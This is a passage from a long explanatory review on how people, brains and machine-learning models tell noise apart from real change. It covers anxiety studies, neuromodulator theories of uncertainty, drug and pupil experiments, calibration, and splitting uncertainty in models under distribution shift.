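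The bucket game was also easier in other ways. Players followed one bird and showed their belief directly, while Pulcu and Browning's participants had to track wins and losses at once and showed what they had learned only by choosing between two shapes. Sample size is a less likely explanation. With 70 people, Pulcu and Browning had roughly a 95% chance of detecting a noise effect as large as the one in the bucket game. That estimate assumes that choices measure learning rates about as precisely as bucket movements do, which may not be true.

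Even a careful learner had little to detect in the noisy blocks of McCoy and Lawson's task. By the correlation formula for pass-or-fail results, neighbouring outcomes in those blocks had a correlation of only about 0.08, and chance alone produces correlations of that size in 135 trials. This may be why volatility affected learning only when noise was low. Noise did make participants less likely to stay with a cup that had just paid off, and when the cups also swapped often, their choices depended less on what they had learned about each cup. McCoy and Lawson interpret this as more exploration rather than slower learning.

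### Anxiety and the perception of change

If anxious people tend to mistake noise for change, their learning rates should rise when outcomes become noisier. Piray and Daw proposed this based on their model, and McCoy and Lawson tested it. In their first experiment, noise made people more likely to switch cups after a loss, and the increase was larger in more anxious people. The repeat did not reproduce this. Instead, anxiety affected how people responded to wins under particular combinations of noise and volatility.

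The first sample was 76% female with an average age of 24, while the second was evenly split by sex with an average age of 33. McCoy and Lawson also added new block orders to the second experiment, which affected the results. They consider that experiment more reliable. In the first experiment, more anxious people were also slightly more accurate overall, so whatever they did differently did not obviously hurt their performance.

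The clearest support for the idea comes from a small sample. In *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty*, Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan (2026) gave 50 people a choice of three options, the best of which paid off 80%, 70% or 60% of the time. The best option changed every 25 trials in slow blocks and every 10 in fast ones. In slow, noisy blocks, the more anxious participants had a learning rate for rewards about 0.25 above the best rate for the task, and in the noisiest of these blocks they earned less than the less anxious participants. Fast blocks showed no such difference. People who mistake noise for change but respond normally to real change would be expected to show this pattern. Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan had preregistered it as one of two possible outcomes, but they had also expected anxious people to learn faster from punishments, which did not happen. In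 a second experiment with 40 people, anxious participants who had more deep sleep overreacted less in stable conditions.

*Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations* (Duda, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much change, or volatility, people expected at the start of a task. The 223 participants chose between three decks of cards, once to win points and once to avoid losing them. People with more physical symptoms of anxiety began with higher expectations of volatility when avoiding losses than when trying to win. People with anhedonia, a loss of interest and pleasure, began with lower expectations in both versions. The effects accounted for about 2% and 4% of the variance. The task did not vary noise independently, so, as Duda and colleagues acknowledge, a high estimate of volatility might reflect unrecognised noise. *Early Life Stress Affects Human Decision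 Making by Increasing Expectations of Volatility* used a model that also estimates noise, and reports higher expectations of volatility in people who experienced stress early in life.

These experiments give only weak support to the idea that anxious people mistake noise for change. In Fang and Piray's full sample, which is more than ten times larger than any of the others, anxiety and depression were associated with faster learning in general but not with the response to noise. That analysis might miss an effect limited to stable, noisy conditions, because it averages the noise effect over stable and volatile blocks.

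### When people know the odds

In the studies described so far, participants had to estimate the levels of volatility and noise themselves. In 2005, Cade Massey and George Wu told participants these levels, so that imprecise estimates would be less of a problem, and found that people still made both kinds of mistake. Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the experiment while scanning participants' brains.

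In their task, a computer draws ten balls, one at a time, from an urn. It starts with a red urn, which contains mostly red balls, and may switch before any draw to a blue urn, which contains mostly blue ones. Once it has switched, it never goes back. After each ball, the participant states the probability that the switch has happened. Before each round, the participant learns two numbers:

- the hazard rate *q*, which is 1%, 5% or 10% per draw;
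- the quality of the signal *d*, which is 1.5, 3 or 9. At *d* = 9, the red urn holds nine red balls for every blue one and the blue urn the reverse. At *d* = 1.5, the urns are 60:40 and 40:60, so a ball says little about which urn it came from.

This gives a three-by-three design with nine conditions. In the main experiment, 30 participants each played 99 rounds over two days. They earned more for accurate estimates and found out after every round whether and when the urn had changed.

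The correct answer comes from the two-state version of Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, which start at zero, each draw gives

new odds = (old odds + *q*) / (1 − *q*) × *d* if the ball is blue, or ÷ *d* if it is red.

Suppose the first ball is blue. With a poor signal and rare change (*d* = 1.5, *q* = 1%), the odds of a switch are 0.01/0.99 × 1.5, or about 0.015, so the participant should put the probability of a switch at 1.5%. With a good signal and frequent change (*d* = 9, *q* = 10%), the odds are 0.1/0.9 × 9 = 1, so the participant should put it at 50%.

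Wang and colleagues measured mistakes with an *index of overreaction*, which is the change in the participant's estimate after a new ball minus the change implied by Bayes' rule. Positive values mean overreaction and negative values mean underreaction. People overreacted most when the signal was poor and change was rare, and underreacted most when the signal was good and change was common.

Massey and Wu's explanation is *system neglect*, which means that people respond mainly to signals and give too little weight to the system that produces them. Wang and colleagues estimated this neglect by fitting a version of Bayes' rule that allows for distorted values of *q* and *d*. On average, participants treated a hazard rate of 1% as if it were 3.7% and one of 10% as if it were 6.5%, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. They treated a signal quality of 1.5 as about 2.0 and one of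 9 as about 3.5, which reduced a sixfold difference to less than twofold.

Someone with these average distortions would give the following estimates:

| | Poor signal, rare change: correct | Poor signal, rare change: with neglect | Good signal, frequent change: correct | Good signal, frequent change: with neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one blue ball | 1.5% | 7% | 50% | 20% |
| After two blue balls | 3.7% | 19% | 92% | 54% |

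For the second ball, the index of overreaction is about +10 percentage points in the first setting and −8 in the second. If every ball were blue, this person would consider a switch more likely than not after four balls in the first setting, when it should take nine. In the second setting, they would put the chance of a switch only slightly above 50% after two balls, when it is already 92%.

Participants' estimates moved in the right direction as *q* and *d* changed, but for both numbers their sensitivity was closer to zero than to the correct amount. How strongly a person distorted the hazard rate had no significant relation to how strongly they distorted signal quality, so neglect was not a single trait. Participants in a control experiment, where the urn never changed, misjudged signal quality in much the same way, so that part of the problem seems to be a general difficulty in weighing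 evidence rather than one specific to detecting change.

Imprecise estimation alone does not easily explain system neglect, since participants knew both numbers exactly. The finding suggests that better information about noise and volatility would not be enough to prevent either mistake, because people also have trouble combining that information with what they see. But people may find a percentage on a screen harder to use than a feel for the environment learned from many outcomes, and this experiment did not compare the two.

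### Two brain networks

The scans suggested that two brain networks had different roles. One included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (in the lower middle of the front of the brain) and the ventral striatum (a deeper structure involved in reward). Activity in these areas varied with how likely participants thought it was that a switch had happened, and with how much they revised that estimate. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was lower when they thought a switch was more likely. The other was a frontoparietal network, which links the front of the brain with areas towards the top and back. Its activity varied with the strength of the latest evidence, meaning the colour of the ball weighted by signal quality.

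Two control experiments, each with 30 new participants, helped rule out simpler explanations. In one, participants estimated which urn the balls came from but knew the urn could not change. In the other, participants only typed numbers shown on a screen. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum did not vary with the reported numbers in either control, so their activity in the main task was probably related to judging change.

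Wang and colleagues tested whether these networks could account for differences in neglect. For each person, they compared how strongly brain activity and estimates varied with *q* and *d*. In four of the five frontoparietal regions, people whose activity varied more with signal quality also used it better in their estimates, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.58. These correlations appeared only after blue balls, which suggested a change. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the two measures were correlated for the hazard rate instead, at about −0.38 after balls of either colour.

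The evidence for this division of labour is weaker than the behavioural evidence. The hazard-rate analysis included 29 people, so its correlation of −0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about −0.65. The contrast between blue and red balls was statistically significant in only two of the five frontoparietal regions. The data are also correlational, so they cannot show whether weak responses in these networks cause people to neglect the odds or merely accompany that neglect.

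## What signals in the brain separate the two?

Brain scans like those of Wang and colleagues show where activity varies with people's judgements about change, but they don't explain how the rest of the brain could receive a signal that its model of the world no longer holds. In an influential theory by Yu and Dayan, two chemicals that reach almost the whole cortex provide that signal. *Noradrenaline*, or norepinephrine, comes from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. Most of the *acetylcholine* in the cortex comes from the basal forebrain. In the theory, acetylcholine represents expected uncertainty and noradrenaline represents unexpected uncertainty, and a high enough level of noradrenaline makes the brain reset its current model.

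### A Kalman filter with an alarm

The 2002 version of the theory adds an alarm to a Kalman filter. Acetylcholine stands for *P*, the variance of the filter's estimate. Noradrenaline stands for the size of the latest prediction error, measured in standard deviations. In a simplified form,

noradrenaline = |*δ*| / √(*P* + *v* + *s*)

The filter updates as usual below a threshold. Above it, the filter treats the hidden value as having jumped and adds a large amount to its uncertainty, which raises the learning rate.

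For the jittery tool with *v* = 1 and *s* = 4, the learning rate settles at 0.39. If the threshold is three standard deviations, a response about eight seconds later than forecast triggers the alarm. If the alarm adds 100 to the variance, the learning rate jumps to 0.96, and the agent replaces nearly all of its old estimate. In Yu and Dayan's simulations, switching off the noradrenaline signal made the average error more than ten times larger, because the filter then adjusted too slowly after sudden jumps.

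### The reset rule

In 2005, Yu and Dayan applied the theory to their coloured-arrow task, in which both the colour that predicts where a light will appear and its reliability can change without warning. A perfect learner would have to consider every colour, every level of reliability and every possible time of the last switch, which they thought was too much for a brain. Their approximate learner instead keeps track of

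- the colour it currently relies on;
- how often that colour points the wrong way (acetylcholine);
- the probability that a different colour has become the predictive one (noradrenaline);
- the number of trials since it adopted the colour.

When the arrow points the right way, both chemical levels fall. When it points the wrong way, the learner compares two explanations. If nothing has changed, the chance of a wrong arrow is the acetylcholine level, *A*. If a different colour now predicts the light, the old arrow points at random and is wrong half the time. With *N* for the noradrenaline level before the miss, the learner should conclude that the colour has changed if

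0.5*N* > *A*(1 − *N*), which is the same as *N* > *A* / (0.5 + *A*)

It then drops the colour, waits a few trials (ten in the simulations) to find a new one, and starts counting again. Otherwise it keeps the colour and raises its estimate of how often the arrow is wrong.

The table gives the noradrenaline threshold for three levels of reliability. The last column applies to a learner that expects a switch about once in 200 trials, has just seen a long run of correct arrows, and keeps *A* fixed.

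| How often the arrow is wrong (*A*) | Noradrenaline level needed for a reset | Wrong arrows in a row before a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 |
| 15% | 23% | 4 |
| 30% | 38% | 8 |

The two chemicals work against each other here, because acetylcholine raises the level of noradrenaline that a reset requires, but they work together in guiding attention. A correct arrow helps people respond faster, and in the model this benefit is proportional to (1 − *A*)(1 − *N*). Either kind of uncertainty makes the learner rely less on the arrow and more on what it sees.

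Yu and Dayan simulated shortages of noradrenaline and acetylcholine. With half the normal noradrenaline, the learner was late to notice the first switch of colour and missed the second. Its acetylcholine level rose gradually as it attributed the growing number of wrong arrows to an unreliable cue. With half the normal acetylcholine, it repeatedly mistook ordinary wrong arrows for switches. Halving both impaired the learner less than halving either one, although these false alarms were still more frequent than normal.

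Some older animal experiments fit this pattern. Rats given idazoxan, a drug that raises noradrenaline, adapted faster when the useful cues in a maze changed from spatial to visual. Clonidine, which lowers noradrenaline, reduced the learning problems caused by damage to the acetylcholine system. An imbalance between two opposing chemicals would explain why lowering noradrenaline helped, whereas a simple shortage of helpful chemicals would not.

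### What makes the pupil dilate

Researchers can't easily measure noradrenaline in a person's brain, so many measure the pupil, which tends to dilate when the locus coeruleus is active. Pajkossy, Gesztesi and Racsmány (2023), in *How uncertain are you?*, had people guess which hand a cartoon figure was hiding a stone in. The figure preferred one hand, and occasionally its preference switched to the other. It used the preferred hand 75% of the time in an experiment with 26 people, and 85% or 65% of the time in another with 37.

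For someone who knows these rates and has chosen the preferred hand, a wrong guess multiplies the odds that the preferred hand has switched by 5.7 at 85%, by 3 at 75% and by 1.9 at 65%. Pupils dilated more after wrong guesses than after right ones in all three conditions, but at 65% the difference appeared only two seconds after the outcome. In that condition, participants also didn't change their choices more often after the preferred hand switched. High expected uncertainty therefore made the changes hard to detect, as the reset rule predicts. But any learner that follows Bayes' rule would show the same pattern, so these results don't identify the chemicals involved.

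The direct effect of a switch on the pupil was less consistent. Pupils dilated more after a switch only in the 75% condition, where the figure switched after the participant had chosen the preferred hand eight times in a row and was probably confident. The other two conditions had about six switches per person, which may have been too few to show an effect.

The pupils can also fail to dilate after a change that is easy to hear. In *Pupil-linked phasic arousal evoked by violation but not emergence of regularity*, Zhao, Chait and colleagues (2019) played people 20 tones a second while they listened for short gaps. In some sequences a repeating ten-tone pattern became random, and in others random tones settled into a pattern. People can detect both changes about equally well, but their pupils dilated only when a pattern broke, first in 18 listeners and then in another 14. Their pupils still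 dilated when the same ten tones continued in random order, so the dilation wasn't a reaction to a new sound.

The explanation is that a wrong tone immediately contradicts a repeating pattern, whereas no single tone contradicts a random sequence. Evidence for a new pattern has to build up, and in the meantime the brain can treat each tone as expected uncertainty. The exception was a single repeated tone, which did make pupils dilate. Two alternating tones had a small effect, and patterns of five or ten tones had none.

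When Zhao and colleagues asked other listeners to report the changes, their pupils also dilated when a pattern emerged, even if they had to wait until the end of the sequence to respond. Which changes trigger dilation therefore depends partly on the task. If pupil size is a fair guide to noradrenaline, then noradrenaline rises automatically when an expectation is broken, but may not rise when a change never clearly breaks one.

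### Drug experiments

Pupil studies show only correlations, but drug studies can test whether a chemical affects learning. Marshall, Mathys and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, gave 128 volunteers either a placebo or a drug that blocks some receptors for noradrenaline, acetylcholine or dopamine. The volunteers pressed one of four buttons to match each picture in a series. A hidden rule made some pictures likely to follow others, and it changed every 50 trials. People respond faster to pictures they expect, so their reaction times show what they have learned.

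Blocking acetylcholine had the clearest effect on the reaction times themselves. After a rare sequence of pictures, people given the blocker were slower than the placebo group by about 0.9 standard deviations. Marshall and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Gaussian filter to separate the kinds of uncertainty. They concluded that noradrenaline affects learning about unexpected changes, while acetylcholine affects whether people attribute surprises to chance or to a change of context. Dopamine seemed to affect how quickly people acted on their beliefs. This is some of the best support for the theory in humans, but the conclusion about noradrenaline depends heavily on the fitted model.

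*The Computational, Pharmacological, and Physiological Determinants of Sensory Learning under Uncertainty* adds evidence from propranolol, which blocks a different type of noradrenaline receptor. A 40-milligram dose lowered people's learning rates and removed the effects of prediction errors and volatility on their pupils.

Raising noradrenaline has less straightforward effects. Jepma and colleagues gave people 40 milligrams of atomoxetine, which slows the removal of noradrenaline from the brain, on one day and a placebo on another. Among the 30 people they analysed, the drug had no average effect on learning rates. But after change-points, it raised the learning rates of people who had learned slowly on placebo and lowered those of people who had learned fast.

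Some of that pattern would appear without any drug, because people who score unusually low on one day tend to score closer to average on another. To check, Jepma and colleagues randomly swapped the drug and placebo labels 100,000 times. An equally strong pattern appeared in 7% of the shuffles for obvious change-points, 4% for subtle ones and 42% for trials without a change. The drug probably affected learning after changes specifically, but the evidence is borderline.

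Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, avoided this problem by measuring baseline performance in a separate session without any capsule. Their 94 participants then took 20 milligrams of methamphetamine on one day and a placebo on another. They learned which symbols were worth gambling on. The favourable odds were 80% for some symbols and 70% for others, and the odds changed every 30 to 35 trials.

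Methamphetamine had no clear effect on the total score, but it helped the half of the group that had done worse at baseline, mainly with the noisier symbols. From about ten trials after a change, their accuracy with those symbols was 74% on the drug and 69% on placebo, while the better half scored 91% on both. The drug didn't speed up learning immediately after a change. According to the fitted model, it helped people give less weight to misleading outcomes when the odds were noisy. This doesn't fit well with a theory in which noradrenaline only signals change, although the effect could come from dopamine, which methamphetamine also raises.

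Tu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty*, let mice choose between two paths to food. An unpleasant puff of air came 75% of the time on one path and 25% on the other. In six mice, a light triggered extra acetylcholine release in the medial prefrontal cortex during about half of the puffs. Four control mice received the light but lacked the protein that makes it effective.

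The control mice learned to prefer the safer path within five days, but the stimulated mice did not. A single surprising puff on the safer path was enough to make the stimulated mice abandon it. The extra acetylcholine also strengthened prefrontal cells' response to surprising puffs.

The reset rule predicts the opposite, because more acetylcholine should make one bad outcome easier to dismiss as noise. The 2002 model might explain the result, since acetylcholine in that model also speeds up ordinary learning. Tu and colleagues point out that too much acetylcholine can be as harmful as too little, so the stimulation may have acted like a shortage. The bursts also lasted only 0.3 seconds, whereas acetylcholine in the theory reflects experience over many trials. Because the result has so many possible explanations, it neither supports nor refutes the theory.

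### Surprise or the need to update?

A surprising outcome doesn't always call for a change in belief. In most experiments with change-points, though, the most surprising outcomes are also the ones people should learn most from, so a brain signal that tracks surprise will also track how much people should learn. To separate the two, researchers need tasks in which errors of the same size call for different responses.

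Kao, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning*, scanned 16 people as they predicted which of ten targets in a circle would be rewarded. In the unstable condition, the best target moved on 35% of trials and was always rewarded, so any miss meant that it had moved. In the noisy condition, it moved on only 2% of trials, but the reward often appeared one or two places away from it. If someone who knew the best target missed by one place, the chance that it had moved was only about 1%, assuming moves are random.

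Participants mostly switched targets after small misses in the unstable condition and were much less likely to do so in the noisy one. Patterns of activity in the posterior parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain, distinguished small misses from large ones only in the noisy condition, where the size mattered. Activity in several frontal areas predicted whether a person would switch next, but the parietal patterns did not. This suggests that parietal areas help interpret an error in its context and that frontal areas are closer to the decision to update, although the sample of 16 people was small.

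A second approach compares lasting changes with outliers, or "oddballs". *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* did this with a game about blocking cannonballs. In one condition the cannon's aim sometimes changed, and in the other an occasional ball landed at random. People should learn a lot from a change in aim and almost nothing from a random ball.

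*Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* (Li, Marble and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea with colours. Participants saw two coloured patches, reproduced them from memory, and predicted the next two. In one block, each patch's average colour had a 15% chance of changing on each trial. In the other, the average drifted slowly, and 15% of the colours were oddballs. Participants learned from the instructions which block was which.

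Pupils dilated more after both change-points and oddballs. The P3a, an early part of the brain's electrical response to surprise that is strongest towards the front of the head, was also larger after both. Larger responses went with more learning in the change-point block but less learning in the oddball block. A signal that simply raised the learning rate would have gone with more learning in both.

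Li and colleagues argue that the signal marks a change in the situation that produced the outcome, even if the change lasts only one trial. After a change-point, the brain should stay with the new situation and learn about it, whereas after an oddball it should keep the odd colour separate from its old expectations and return to them. On this account, noradrenaline helps the brain stop applying its current model, but the brain needs other knowledge to decide whether to replace that model for good. The participants got that knowledge from the instructions. An agent without it would have to wait for the next outcome, as in the earlier examples of a slow tool.

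This also complicates Jepma and colleagues' finding that a larger P3 response predicted faster learning. Their task had change-points but no oddballs, so it couldn't separate surprise from updating. They also measured the P3 towards the back of the head, and Li and colleagues found that this later part of the response did not reliably track changes of situation.

### How far one chemical matches one uncertainty

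The evidence suggests that noradrenaline helps the brain respond to surprises its current model doesn't explain, and that acetylcholine helps it decide how much to trust that model. It doesn't show that the roles divide strictly, with each chemical signaling one kind of uncertainty. None of these experiments measured both chemicals directly while varying noise and change, and the indirect measures don't separate the two chemicals.

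A dilated pupil can't be attributed to noradrenaline alone, because acetylcholine activity also affects pupil size, at least in animals, as Pajkossy and colleagues note. Drugs that act on acetylcholine also alter the P3. Jepma and colleagues couldn't tell whether noradrenaline or dopamine caused the effect they found with atomoxetine, because the drug raises both in the cortex and locus coeruleus cells release both.

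In Yu and Dayan's theory, acetylcholine signals both ignorance and noise, but an agent should learn faster when it is ignorant and slower when its observations are noisy. Acetylcholine alone therefore couldn't set the learning rate correctly. The 2005 model avoids this problem by separately storing the number of trials since the last reset, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex.

Yu and Dayan also acknowledge that expected and unexpected uncertainty are not sharply distinct, because someone who has seen many switches comes to expect them. They suggest that noradrenaline follows whatever is relatively more unexpected at the time, so the same event could trigger a stronger signal in a beginner than in an expert.

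## Does a model's confidence show that the world has changed?

In Yu and Dayan's theory, the brain has separate signals for known unreliability and for surprise. A typical machine-learning model gives only one number with each answer, its confidence that the answer is right. That number can stay high after the world has changed, though people often take a high number as a sign that nothing is wrong.

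### Calibration before and after a change

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To calculate it, sort the predictions into buckets by confidence, then add up over the buckets:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bucket) × |accuracy in the bucket − average confidence in the bucket|

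Suppose a model predicts whether each call to the price tool will succeed. It gives 95% for easy requests and 70% for hard ones:

| Requests | Confidence | Successes before the server move | Successes after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy | 95% | 76 (95%) | 60 (75%) |
| 20 hard | 70% | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) |

Before the move, 10 of the 100 calls fail and the ECE is zero. Afterwards, 30 fail, both buckets are off by 20 points, and the ECE is 0.20. The model's average confidence is 90% in both periods because it calculates its confidence from the requests, which have not changed.

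Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of cases. A more accurate model of the old data would not help here, because nothing in a request shows that the tool has moved. The evidence is in the outcomes, which CUSUM uses.

Confidence is more likely to fall when the inputs themselves look different. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now given. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased.

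*Temperature scaling*, the standard fix for poor calibration, divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. It kept the expected calibration error (ECE) low for mild distortions, but the error rose sharply for strong ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When Ovadia and colleagues tested models trained on handwritten digits with images that weren't digits, most still gave confident answers.

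Newer image models have the same problem. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained models to recognise facial expressions and then corrupted the test photographs. Under the most severe corruption, a single model's accuracy fell from 85% to 61% and its ECE rose to 0.27. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was still about 88%. This time, a single model with temperature scaling was better calibrated at that severity than an ensemble of five, with an ECE of 0.151 compared with 0.170. Both were still miscalibrated enough to mislead an agent that took their confidence literally.

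### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

An ensemble can also give some indication of why a prediction is uncertain. The *entropy* of a prediction, −Σ *p* ln *p* over the possible outcomes, is zero when the model is certain and highest when every outcome is equally likely. For an ensemble,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement between members

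The first term on the right is the standard estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is the standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Here are three cases, in nats, in which two models predict whether the next call to the price tool will succeed:

| Probability of success, by model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
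| 90% and 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in both of the first two cases. Every model predicts about 50% in the first case, while in the second some predictions are fairly close to 0% and others are fairly close to 100%.

Ideally, a shift would raise only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Models trained separately on the same data should agree about familiar cases, including how noisy they are, but may disagree about unfamiliar ones because their training doesn't force them to agree there. An agent could then treat high average entropy as noise and high disagreement as a sign of change.

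Disagreement can miss a change, as the third case shows. If both models learned about the price tool before the server move, both still give 90% afterwards, so their disagreement is zero. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) makes the general point that disagreement reflects conflict among the hypotheses an ensemble contains, and can't reveal that the right hypothesis is missing. Disagreement also can't exceed ln *M* for an ensemble of *M* models, or about 1.6 nats for five, so shifts of very different sizes can get similar scores.

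Noise further limits how large the disagreement term can be, because the total can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. If one model gives a 60% chance of success and the other 40%, the aleatoric part already takes up 0.673 of the possible 0.693 nats. That leaves only 0.020 for disagreement, even though the models favour opposite outcomes. When outcomes are very noisy, this measure could therefore miss real epistemic uncertainty.

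### Are the two estimates really different?

If the two estimates always rise and fall together, separating them gives an agent no extra information. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) calculated both for twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in exactly the same order.

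Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, so models have fewer examples to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, using a different method of splitting the uncertainty. They conclude that the formulas do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test, because good estimates of ignorance and noise must be correlated if the two occur together in a dataset. They instead changed ignorance and noise one at a time. Training on less data should raise only the estimate of ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), and shuffling some of the training labels should raise only the estimate of noise (aleatoric uncertainty).

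For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed because its correlation with the drop in accuracy caused by shuffled labels was only 0.015. The aleatoric estimate failed because its correlation with the drop caused by a shortage of data had an absolute value of 0.947. High disagreement in such an ensemble is therefore some evidence of missing knowledge, but high average entropy isn't good evidence of noise.

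The result was much worse for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on a smaller set of images. Both unwanted correlations were above 0.9. Most models in use today start from a pretrained network, so this case is probably more relevant.

De Jong and colleagues measured averages over a whole dataset, but an estimate can behave well on average and still be little help with any one input. Aldomà and colleagues showed this by swapping up to half of the cat and dog labels in a training set. The average aleatoric estimate rose and the average epistemic estimate stayed roughly flat, as the theory predicts. But at every noise level, images with higher aleatoric scores also had higher epistemic scores. This relationship hardly changed as noise increased, so it doesn't seem to come from the amount of noise in the labels. They attribute it to the calculation, because both scores are computed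 from the same predictions. Their networks were small and only about 68% accurate, so the exact relationship may differ in stronger models.

So a single surprising input with a high epistemic score may just be ambiguous. Averaging the score over many inputs might be more informative, but the agent would then face the usual trade-off between delay and false alarms in monitoring a stream of results.

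### What happens to the two estimates under a shift

Few of those tests involved an actual shift in the inputs. In *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yi and Bessa (2026) designed a method to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by training three networks in turn. The first predicts the average outcome, the second estimates the noise (aleatoric uncertainty), and the third produces a spread of plausible predictions that gives the epistemic uncertainty. On shifted image data, both uncertainty estimates rose, though Yi and Bessa acknowledge that only the epistemic one should have.

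In the facial-expression study, Inoshita and Ueno measured how well each score detected corrupted photographs. They used the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted photograph gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. The epistemic score, which was supposed to detect change, averaged 0.599, barely better than the 0.587 averaged by the aleatoric score, which was supposed to measure noise.

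Detection depended heavily on how strange the new images were:

| New images | AUROC of the epistemic score |
|---|---|
| Faces from a different collection | 0.538 |
| Corrupted faces, highest severity | 0.699 |
| Images that did not show a face | 0.754 |

Inoshita and Ueno consider the first result desirable because, by a statistical measure, the other collection differs only mildly from the training photographs. But the models were about 71% accurate on that collection, compared with 86% on the original test set. Some of the drop may come from the two collections labeling expressions differently. Even so, someone relying on the model would want to know about the drop, and would get almost no warning of it from the epistemic score.

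The epistemic score was much better at detecting ambiguous faces than at detecting changed conditions. Ten people had labelled each face, and the score picked out the faces they disagreed about most with an AUROC of 0.861.

This matters for the rule Inoshita and Ueno propose, which rejects an image when its epistemic score is high and reports it as ambiguous when only its aleatoric score is high. With the threshold set to reject 70% of corrupted images, the rule kept 18% of the ambiguous clean faces, so it mistook most of this noise for change. A rule based on a single model's confidence kept 10%. Rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30%, so both rules did worse than chance on these faces, although Inoshita and Ueno count the gain over the single model as a clear improvement.

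Aldomà and colleagues got a similar result with a bigger shift. They trained an ensemble on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed in photographs of house numbers. The house numbers did not have consistently higher epistemic scores than the familiar images. When they set aside the most uncertain images, the ensemble was more accurate on the rest if they ranked the images by aleatoric score rather than epistemic score.

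They argue that a model needs a third quantity, an estimate of how typical the input is of its training data. In their experiment, adding the true value improved the results substantially. A real system would have to estimate that value, and they note that models built to do so sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more typical than familiar ones. The estimate also wouldn't help with the price tool, where the inputs stay typical and only the outcomes change.

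### A study that found almost no correlation

By contrast, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.048 between its aleatoric and epistemic scores over 21,324 pedestrian detections in video.

Kumar and colleagues computed their scores from a network's internal representation of each image, known as its features, rather than with the entropy formula. The epistemic score combines three measurements of whether similar examples are scarce, whether the nearby examples vary in only a few ways, and whether the network's layers represent the image inconsistently. They chose the weights on these measurements partly to reduce the correlation with the aleatoric score. With equal weights, the average correlation was 0.23 in absolute size, still far lower than with the entropy formula, so the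 choice of weights explains only part of the difference between the two methods.

A low correlation also doesn't show that each score measures what its name suggests. Their aleatoric score, used as a sign of noise, is a *Mahalanobis distance*, which is how far an image's features lie from the average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Mucsányi and colleagues found that a closely related distance worked instead as a sign of unfamiliarity. It was the best of their methods at detecting shifted images, but it had no correlation with how much people disagreed about the labels.

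The two studies are hard to compare. Kumar and colleagues validated their score by showing that it rises as the detector's boxes fit the pedestrians less well, which could result from either blur or an unusual scene. Mucsányi and colleagues gave their method examples of the same corruptions it later had to detect, and its advantage disappeared when those corruptions became one step stronger.

Kumar and colleagues show that their split is useful for deciding when a video system should switch to a larger model. Using it saved 58% of the computation, compared with 45% when the system used total uncertainty. This is good evidence for separating the scores when deciding how much computation to use, but much weaker evidence that a high epistemic score means the world has changed.

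### Confidence in language-model agents

The entropy split is hard to apply to a language model. A deployed model is usually a single trained network, so there is no second network whose predictions can be compared with its own. As Lin and colleagues point out, the formula then sets the epistemic part to zero and counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model is uncertain only because it lacks a fact. Researchers have tried substitutes, such as training several small add-ons to the same network. De Jong and colleagues' results for pretrained image models suggest that these substitutes should be used with caution, though language models may behave differently.

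Agents add another difficulty, because a task can take dozens of steps and a user mostly cares whether the whole run succeeds. Calibrated confidence at each step is not enough to predict that. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the run. But the run succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

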